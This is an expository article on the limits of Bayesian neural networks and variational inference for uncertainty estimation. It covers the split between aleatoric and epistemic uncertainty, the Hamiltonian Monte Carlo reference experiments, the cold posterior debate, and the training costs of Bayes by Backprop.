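# Limits of Bayesian neural networks and evidential deep learning as sources of uncertainty for predictive models

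## What an uncertainty estimate has to add to a prediction

A predictive model is a trained function that maps an input to a label, a number or a set of class probabilities. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that develops ways to measure how far a user should rely on such a prediction. Some of these methods build the measure into the model. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) instead of a single value for each, and evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities. Whether either method is worth using depends first on what an ordinary model already provides.

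An ordinary neural-network classifier outputs numbers that look like a measure of uncertainty but don't show how much evidence supports them. The softmax, its last step, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and training pushes these numbers towards the labels in the training data. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, describe the output as a single point in the space of possible class distributions, which can express uncertainty between the classes but not uncertainty that comes from knowing little about the input.

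A predicted probability does not show how much evidence supports it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) discusses an example from Kull and Flach in which a weather forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but has hardly any data behind her best estimate of 20% for another. A classifier would output only 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves out this difference. A high probability does not guarantee a correct prediction either. The paper reproduces two test photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabeled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83.14% and 87.63%.

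Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives an example of the uncertainty estimate a user would want. A model trained on a sine curve between −π and π outputs a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Outside that interval, the mean is wrong and the standard deviation grows accordingly.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model and should shrink as relevant data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with a vocabulary question. Nobody can give a better probability than one half that a fair coin will land heads. Someone who knows no Swahili may also answer one half when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can remove that uncertainty by looking the word up.

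A system that must act immediately and cannot decline needs only the best available probability, so it doesn't need to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Bayesians often use this argument for not separating the two. The distinction matters when the user can hand the case to a person, wait, or pay for more labels. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

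Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about which model in a chosen family fits best and doubt about whether the family contains a good model at all. A distribution over the weights of one network architecture covers only the first kind. They argue that neural networks are flexible enough for the second kind nearly to vanish, as long as the other assumptions hold, including the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those used in training, and these are the inputs for which users most want a warning.

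### Averaging over plausible networks

Classical training looks for one best setting of the weights, w. The Bayesian treatment keeps every setting in play and weighs each by its plausibility. It needs a prior p(w), the distribution over weights before the training data D come into account, and a likelihood p(D|w), the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have come in:

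p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

The prediction for a new input x is then an average over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior density:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Networks with different weights that fit the training data equally well make similar predictions where the data determine the answer. Far from the data, their predictions can differ, and this difference indicates epistemic uncertainty.

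For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, both integrals have exact formulas. For a neural network, the predictive integral has no closed form, as *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) points out. The weights pass through many layers of nonlinear functions, and the resulting posterior has millions of dimensions and many separate peaks. The constant p(D) is an integral over the same space, and the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) identifies it as a main source of the difficulty.

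Brute-force numerical integration also fails. A grid with ten values per weight needs 10^100 evaluations for a network of only a hundred weights. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) notes that in high dimensions the posterior mass sits in vanishingly small regions, which a coarser grid would miss.

Practitioners therefore draw a modest number M of weight settings from the posterior, or from something meant to resemble it, and average their predictions:

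p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x,w_m)

Methods differ largely in how they choose those M weight settings. Ordinary regularised training amounts to M = 1. It seeks the MAP estimate, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, so there are no predictions from other networks to compare.

### Splitting the total

Averaging individual predictions improves the final prediction but hides how well supported it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin. The average probability of heads is one half if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, but also if the coin is known to be fair. Telling the two cases apart requires keeping the individual predictions and comparing them with their average.

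The usual tool is Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the classes c. It is zero for a certain prediction and reaches ln 2 = 0.693 for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction divides exactly into two parts:

H[p(y|x,D)] = E_w H[p(y|x,w)] + I(y; w | x, D)

The expected entropy, E_w H, is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the right weights were known. The mutual information, I, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the average amount by which learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, and in practice it is computed by subtracting E_w H from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Four cases with two classes show how it behaves.

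| Probability of the first class among plausible networks | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

A user who sees only the averaged class probability gets 0.5 both when all networks output 0.5 and when half output 0.99 and half 0.01. In the first case, all the uncertainty is about the outcome, and knowing the right weights would not reduce it. In the second, each network has an entropy of only −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056. Subtracting this from the averaged prediction's entropy of 0.693 gives a mutual information of 0.637, so nearly all the uncertainty is about which network is right.

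The lower rows show where the measure is open to criticism. Networks that output 0.7 and 0.3 favour different classes, yet the mutual information is small because each network is unsure. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list this among the known weaknesses of the decomposition. The evenly spread case usually represents complete ignorance about a probability, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that an epistemic measure should peak there. Mutual information is only 0.193 in that case, less than a third of its value for the two confident camps.

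Some researchers prefer the variance of the class probability across networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts it on the ground that it avoids such objections, but this one still applies. The variance is 0.240 for the two confident camps and 0.083 for the even spread, so it ranks the cases the same way. Both quantities are useful measures of disagreement among the networks, but disagreement is not quite the same as ignorance.

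Even when the posterior is exact, the terms that divide predictive uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts are only estimates, and they are least dependable where data are scarce. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trained models simple enough for exact inference on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. They compared the mutual information, which estimates reducible uncertainty, with the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring. With few observations the two could differ widely, because a model with little data simulates future data badly. The gap closed as data accumulated.

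The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the chosen features and model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. If the model has only the first feature, uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric, because more data of that kind can't remove it. Adding the second feature makes the uncertainty resolvable, though the model then needs more data to find the boundary. Similarly, a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries will settle on the best straight line, even with unlimited data, when the true boundary is curved. Its mutual information falls to zero, and the remaining errors appear aleatoric although a better model would remove them. A low estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore applies only within the chosen model class and features.

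### Intrinsic and extrinsic methods

*Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced IBM's open-source toolkit UQ360, sorts methods by how they obtain uncertainty from a model. Intrinsic methods are designed to produce uncertainty estimates along with predictions, while extrinsic methods extract an estimate afterwards from a model that wasn't built to provide one. More precisely, an intrinsic method gets uncertainty from a distribution over the model's weights or from outputs the model was trained to give, while an extrinsic method adds an estimate without changing the trained weights. Extrinsic methods include training a second model to predict the first one's errors, and conformal prediction, which turns predictions into sets of labels with a stated coverage rate.

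Two of the five intrinsic methods that matter most here are variational inference and the Laplace approximation. Variational inference uses optimisation to find the closest distribution to the posterior within a simpler family, and replaces the posterior with it. This family is usually the mean-field one, in which every weight varies independently. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and takes its spread from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss there.

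Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random part of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the network several times and measuring the spread of the answers. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Evidential deep learning needs only one network and one pass. The network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers determine a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities.

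The Laplace approximation is hard to place in this scheme, because a user can fit it to a network that someone else has already trained. In *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) instead sort techniques by timing, into those that are post-hoc, integral to training or intrinsic to the model. Under their classification, a Laplace approximation fitted after training is post-hoc.

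The method counts as intrinsic here because its uncertainty comes from replacing the fixed weights with a distribution over them, and depends on the quality of that distribution. There is a precedent in UQ360, where Ghosh and colleagues list the infinitesimal jackknife with the intrinsic methods, although it needs only one ordinary training run and then estimates how the parameters would shift under perturbed data. Shen and colleagues likewise count ensembles as intrinsic, which fits because an ensemble is a small set of equally weighted weight settings. The label "intrinsic" therefore doesn't indicate whether a method requires retraining, so anyone with a finished model has to check that separately.

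### Three measures of quality

Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p(y|x) over test cases, where y is the true label. Lower is better. A probability of 0.99 on the true label gives a loss of 0.010, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

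Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 cases and right in 80, that bin has a gap of 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. A useless model can also score well, since one that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is well calibrated. The measure also covers the whole range of confidence, whereas Canal and colleagues observe that a decision with a single cut-off needs accurate confidence only near that cut-off.

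Both measures normally use the averaged prediction, so they don't reflect how uncertainty is split between the two kinds. The first two rows of the table would have the same negative log-likelihood and calibration error on the same labels.

Testing the epistemic part of the uncertainty requires a task on which it should make a difference, usually the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The test gives each of a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs an uncertainty score, then computes the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a good value does not make the scores meaningful as probabilities, and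 it applies only to the kind of unfamiliar input in the test. The standard baseline uses only the ordinary classifier and flags inputs whose highest class probability is low. A mutual information score that does not beat this baseline adds nothing to the original prediction for that task.

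## Choosing a prior and a likelihood, and what exact inference would cost

A posterior over weights depends on the choice of prior and likelihood, and the usual calculation also assumes that the training examples are independent. Exact inference would rely on the same assumptions, so a better approximation can't correct them if they are wrong.

### Assumptions behind the posterior

The standard prior is a zero-mean Gaussian in which the weights are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Researchers use it mainly because it is convenient. A single weight has no meaning from which an expert could judge its plausible range, and *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) notes that choosing a prior is not straightforward for models with thousands or millions of parameters. An expert is more likely to have views about the function the network computes, such as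 how much its output should change between two similar images. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, but that implied prior depends on the architecture and is hard to foresee. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists designing suitable priors and likelihoods among the method's complications.

A user can see what a prior over weights implies by drawing random weights from it and running the untrained network on real inputs. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a prior variance of 1, a typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph. Nobody familiar with the task would expect nearly all the photographs to belong to the same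 one or two classes. The average over 100 draws was close to uniform, so the problem was visible only in individual draws. Scaling the variance layer by layer, with a rule used to initialise networks, did not remove it. The check needs no training, so it takes little compute to run before committing to a prior.

The likelihood is an assumption about how the labels arose. Classification usually uses a categorical likelihood, which treats each label as one random draw from the class probabilities that the network outputs. Regression usually uses a Gaussian likelihood, which assumes Gaussian noise around the predicted value. If real errors are occasionally very large, this likelihood gives those few cases too much influence over the posterior.

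If the examples are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example. Consecutive video frames or several scans of one patient are not independent, so the product counts each one as new evidence although it adds little. For example, with a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 coin tosses, the posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.131. Entering the same ten results ten times reduces it to 0.045 without adding any information. Near-duplicates in a training set shrink a network's epistemic uncertainty in the same way.

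### From training loss to posterior

Ordinary training already contains a prior and a likelihood. It minimises the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(y_i|x_i,w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the categorical likelihood, so under independence the sum equals −ln p(D|w). For a Gaussian prior with variance α², −ln p(w) is ‖w‖²/(2α²) plus a constant. If λ = 1/(nα²), multiplying L by n therefore gives −ln p(D|w) − ln p(w), up to a constant, so ordinary regularised training is a search for the MAP estimate. Tuning weight decay for accuracy is in effect choosing a prior variance by trial and error. With 40,960 training images and a prior variance of 1/5, the matching weight decay is 5/40,960, or about 0.00012.

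Data augmentation breaks this correspondence. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each photograph, and the loss averages ln p over those versions. Wenzel and colleagues point out that the result is not a formal likelihood. Suppose a network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 on one version of an image and 0.5 on another. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the first class and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for the second, which add up to 0.894 instead of 1. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.7 and 0.3, a valid distribution, but standard training doesn't do this.

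Researchers also disagree about how many examples an augmented image represents. Wenzel and colleagues' analysis implies that n should remain the number of original images. Some earlier implementations multiplied n by 5 or 10, which narrowed the posterior.

Batch normalisation causes a different problem. It rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. The likelihood then no longer splits into one factor per example. Many image classifiers were trained with both techniques, and for them the posterior p(w|D) that a method would approximate has no clean definition.

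### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment

Izmailov and colleagues studied how Bayesian neural networks behave when inference is as accurate as possible, regardless of how much computation it takes. They turned off data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with a technique that treats each image separately. They then sampled weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error the steps introduce. As the run gets longer, the distribution of the samples converges to the true posterior. Every step needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, because gradients from random batches would bias the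 samples.

The main experiment ran a ResNet-20 on 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's chips for neural networks. The team kept 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that each device could hold exactly 80. They set the path length to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. For a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is 0.70248, so one sample takes 70,248 steps at a step size of 0.00001. Larger steps require less computation but make the simulated path less accurate. In a separate test, raising the step size to 0.0005 cut the average acceptance probability from 72.2% to 12.5%.

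The experiment ran three independent chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each while it settled and keeping the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the training data (epochs), so the 870 samples took about 61.1 million, consistent with the paper's figure of over 60 million. The paper's table of settings gives 50 million, which matches the total for the 720 kept samples alone. The ordinary network trained for 500 epochs, so the same computation would train it about 122,000 times. One sample took roughly an hour, so each chain took about 12 days.

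The table compares the reference result with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference predict the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is a sampler that reduces computation by using random batches and skipping the accept-or-reject rule. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, both measures compare one chain with the other two.

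| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with reference | Total variation from reference | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% |
| Single ordinary network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% |
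| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | 78.80% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best accuracy and likelihood on ordinary test images. It also beat the alternatives on both measures for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On five small regression datasets, it usually matched or beat the other methods. These results are the best evidence that averaging over the posterior can improve predictions, even with a plain Gaussian prior.

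The uncertainty estimates improved less. On CIFAR-10 the sampled model was somewhat underconfident, and the deep ensemble and variational inference were better calibrated. The sampled model detected out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both with about 1/2,400 of the computation. A specialised detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached 0.882 and 0.991. All the scores for the sampled model used the highest class probability, so this test does not show how well mutual information would have worked.

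Deep ensembles came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference did, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. The reference also has some error, since one chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of test images. When Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, the chains looked alike for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but for some weights they were clearly sampling from different distributions. No test can rule out that every chain missed an important region of the posterior.

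In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) concluded that even the most computationally intensive inference does not represent the posterior faithfully. They also found that, across eight datasets and four inference methods, networks with fixed values for some weights could match and sometimes beat fully Bayesian ones. In a small example, sampling only the weights of the first hidden layer gave similar uncertainty and ran about seven times faster. This is the best reply to the objection that Bayesian inference takes too much computation, though a network built this way can no longer be said to approximate the full posterior.

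Other researchers have tried to make the sampler faster. In *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) transform the weights so that the posterior approaches the prior as the layers get wider. Their sampler explores the posterior faster in wider networks, whereas such samplers usually slow down as dimensions are added. However, the advantage depends on width. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, still describes exact inference as computationally prohibitive, and the 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg still treats the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues as the gold standard.

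### Failure on corrupted images

The last column of the table comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The 720 sampled networks together did no better on average than one ordinary network, and they did worse when the corruption was strong, even though people often use Bayesian methods for such conditions. The deep ensemble was about six percentage points more accurate.

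Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the failure with a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under strong noise, the ordinary network classified nearly 60% of images correctly, while a single posterior sample classified only about 20% correctly. They attribute this gap to each sampled network fitting the training data less well than an optimised one. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

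Weights that the data leave undetermined probably contribute. If a pixel near the corner is black, with value zero, in every training image, a first-layer weight that multiplies it has no effect on the likelihood, so the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the weight towards zero, but a posterior sample keeps it at a random value. That value has no effect while the pixel is zero, but when noise makes the pixel non-zero, the weight passes the noise into the rest of the network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to that of the prior, so the data had barely narrowed them individually.

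Every approximation in the table was more accurate than the reference on corrupted images, but Izmailov and colleagues suggest that such improvements may be a sign of poor posterior approximation. A vendor who reports good accuracy on degraded inputs may have a useful product, but that accuracy isn't evidence of accurate Bayesian inference.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the prior and likelihood are right and inference is exact, no other weighting of the networks should predict better on average than the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues found that a sharper distribution often did predict better. They introduced a temperature T:

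p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A cold posterior, with temperature T below 1, is narrower than the ordinary posterior, which has T = 1. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. If the posterior is Gaussian, its standard deviation falls to √0.1, or 32%, of its value at T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues' Bayesian ResNet-20 predicted worse on CIFAR-10 at temperature T = 1 than an ordinary network did. Its accuracy and likelihood improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the average over samples still beat the ordinary network at T = 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, and they found that many earlier papers had cooled the posterior, sometimes by accident. Their sampler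 used random batches, but it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems, where both did best at T = 1. They concluded that inaccurate sampling did not cause the poor predictions at T = 1.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation. They reran the CIFAR-10 code from Wenzel and colleagues and found that cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.46% to 91.12% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.93% to 85.20% without. Removing batch normalisation did not change this pattern. On IMDB, where neither team used augmentation, the published code with default settings reached 85.5% at T = 1, well above the reported 81%, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also performed best at T = 1. In Wenzel and colleagues' own test without augmentation or batch normalisation, cooling raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and did not improve likelihood,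 a result they called slightly inconclusive. Augmentation is therefore a convincing explanation for the large effect on CIFAR-10, but not the only one. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that later work still found the effect after treating augmentation in a properly Bayesian way.

Another explanation is that the categorical likelihood does not match how people build datasets. This argument grew out of a disagreement about whether a cold posterior can be Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) proposed treating it as the ordinary posterior of a model with likelihood p(y|x,w)^(1/T). Wenzel and colleagues objected that these powers do not add up to one. At T = 1/2, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which leaves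 0.48 unassigned. They rejected assigning the remainder to an extra outcome because that outcome could never occur.

Data curation can supply that outcome. Suppose a dataset with two classes keeps an image only if two annotators independently choose the same label. If each picks the first class with probability 0.6, they agree on it with probability 0.36 and on the second class with probability 0.16. With probability 0.48 they disagree, and the curators drop the image. A label that survives carries the evidence of two ordinary labels, so sharpening the likelihood is correct. Real curation is messier, and few datasets come with enough information to work out the right temperature.

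The evidence against the standard Gaussian prior is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues showed that it implies strange functions, but changing its variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin and colleagues designed priors to match the weights of trained networks. These priors improved performance on several image datasets and weakened the effect in fully connected networks, but slightly strengthened it in ResNets. Izmailov and colleagues tested three families of prior on IMDB and found accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, a difference too small to matter to most users.

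In the newest experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to 10^−7. The prior family made little difference, while the inference method mattered much more. Cooling clearly improved mean-field variational inference, perhaps by compensating for errors in the approximation. Methods based on several interacting networks were less sensitive to temperature. The experiment used no data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain why cooling helped here. However, the team fixed the scale of each prior and tested only simple families, so the experiment does not show that priors in general are unimportant.

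*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings, arguing that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data poorly. It also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different prior and likelihood, which supports tuning T to correct underfitting.

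Tuning T on validation data takes little compute and often improves predictions, but it changes what the uncertainty estimate means, because the width of the posterior and the mutual information then depend partly on a setting chosen for predictive performance. As T approaches zero, the samples collapse onto MAP estimates and disagreement within each peak of the posterior disappears. Judging a claim about epistemic uncertainty therefore requires knowing which temperature the developers used and how they chose it.

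### Whether the prior favours networks that generalise

Gelada and Buckman raised a more basic objection in a blog post. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit training sets with deliberately wrong labels. Take the true function f and a second function g that fits the same training data D but is wrong on other inputs. Both give the training labels a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule reduces to

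p(f|D) / p(g|D) = p(f) / p(g)

If two functions fit the training data equally well and the prior treats them alike, so does the posterior, even if only one of them generalises. More training data won't help as long as both functions fit it. A useful prior must therefore favour functions that generalise. Gelada and Buckman doubted that a Gaussian prior over weights does this, because it gives similar density to nearby weight settings and training moves the weights only slightly, whether the labels are right or wrong. They speculated that Bayesian neural networks might work only because their approximations miss the true posterior.

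Wilson and Izmailov argue that a network's ability to fit wrong labels is not evidence against a vague prior over its weights. Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions, can also fit random labels, but they generalise well from real ones. Generalisation depends on how much prior probability each kind of function receives. They measured this with the marginal likelihood p(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. As they corrupted more labels, the marginal likelihood fell for a Gaussian process, and an approximation of it fell for a Bayesian neural network. The prior therefore favours the correctly labelled data, even though the network can fit either version.

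The equation from Gelada and Buckman is correct, but it compares only two functions. A prediction depends on the combined probability of all the weight settings that give each answer, and settings that generalise may greatly outnumber those that don't, even if all have the same density. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results also count against their speculation, since the closest available approximation to the true posterior predicted ordinary test images better than methods that need less computation. The objection is stronger for corrupted images, where the training data leave many weights undetermined and the prior determines what the network does.

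*Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) describes proofs that the posterior concentrates around the true function at a nearly optimal rate as data accumulate, if the architecture and prior are chosen carefully. Such results apply as the dataset grows without bound, and do not establish how wide the posterior should be for a single dataset and a default Gaussian prior.

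## Training a network by variational inference and what it costs

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed about 61 million passes through the training data to approximate one posterior. Variational inference takes about as many passes as ordinary training. It searches a simpler family of distributions for the q closest to the posterior. The usual family is mean-field Gaussians, which require learning a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight. They treat the weights as independent, which distorts the uncertainty.

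### The objective

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]. It is zero when q and p are identical and large when q puts probability where p has little. Writing out the posterior with Bayes' rule gives

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w|D)) = KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[ln p(D|w)] + ln p(D)

The last term contains the integral that makes exact inference so difficult. It does not depend on q, so the optimiser can ignore it. Minimising the other two terms is the same as maximising

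E_q[ln p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which is high when networks drawn from q fit the training labels. The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the objective cannot exceed ln p(D), so it is usually called the evidence lower bound.

For one weight with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance α², the penalty is

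ln(α/σ) + (μ² + σ²)/(2α²) − 1/2

With α = 1 and μ = 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.125 for σ = 1 and 1.933 for σ = 0.1. The μ² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithm grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so training never shrinks the weight's distribution to a single value.

The data determine how far σ shrinks. Suppose the average loss per example has second derivative h with respect to this weight. Spreading the weight by σ raises the expected loss over n examples by nhσ²/2, and balancing that against the penalty gives

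σ² = 1/(nh + 1/α²)

A weight that strongly affects the loss therefore gets a narrow distribution, and one with no effect keeps the spread of the prior. The formula is exact only for a quadratic loss, but it shows what the training algorithms are designed to find.

### Bayes by Backprop

The best-known algorithm is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, but here the weights are random and the optimiser needs to adjust μ and σ. The solution is to draw the randomness separately. Each training step goes as follows:

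1. Draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε, where σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). The optimiser adjusts ρ, which can take any value, while σ stays positive.
3. Run the network on a batch with these weights and compute ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D|w).
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to w.
5. Update μ with that gradient, and update ρ with the same gradient multiplied by ε and by the slope of σ.

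Let g be the gradient of −ln p(D|w) − ln p(w) at the sampled weight w. For a Gaussian q, the terms from ln q(w) mostly cancel, leaving a gradient of g for μ and gε − 1/σ for σ. When σ = 0.05 and the noise ε = 1.2, g = 10 gives a gradient for σ of 12 − 20 = −8, so the step widens the distribution. With g = 30, the gradient is 36 − 20 = 16, so the step narrows it. A large positive gε means the loss rises steeply in the direction of the noise.

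The penalty applies once to the whole dataset, so the loss for each batch should include only a share of it. Blundell and colleagues found that halving the share from one batch to the next worked well. With four batches, the shares are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

On the MNIST digits, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.88% with plain training and 1.36% with dropout. Bayes by Backprop reached 1.32% with a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian, but 2.04% with a single Gaussian prior, which is worse than plain training. Classification error is weak evidence of the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The evidence for their quality came from smaller tasks, such as fitting a noisy curve, where the prediction intervals widened with distance from the training data.

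### The added cost of training

Every weight now needs two learned numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so the parameter count doubles. Blundell and colleagues reduced the storage needed after training by removing the 75% of weights with the lowest ratio of |μ| to σ, and the error stayed at 1.24%. The remaining quarter, with two numbers each, takes half the storage of a network with one number per weight. Training still has to handle the full set of weights.

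Doubling the number of parameters can more than double the memory needed for training. In *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Kim (2026) measured memory and training time for a vision transformer with about 305 million weights. Standard variational inference used 6.85 GB of graphics memory and took 0.301 seconds per step, compared with 2.09 GB and 0.203 seconds for ordinary training. For a ResNet-101, variational inference increased the time per step from 0.126 to 0.246 seconds.

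The gradients are also noisier, because they depend on the random ε as well as on the random batch. Averaging over several weight samples per step reduces the noise, but each extra sample needs another forward and backward pass. Blundell and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 samples. They report that an iteration of their method took about twice as long as one with dropout.

Finally, the developer must choose a prior, an initial spread and a schedule for the penalty, then train or retrain the network. An existing network can supply starting values for the means but not for the spreads.

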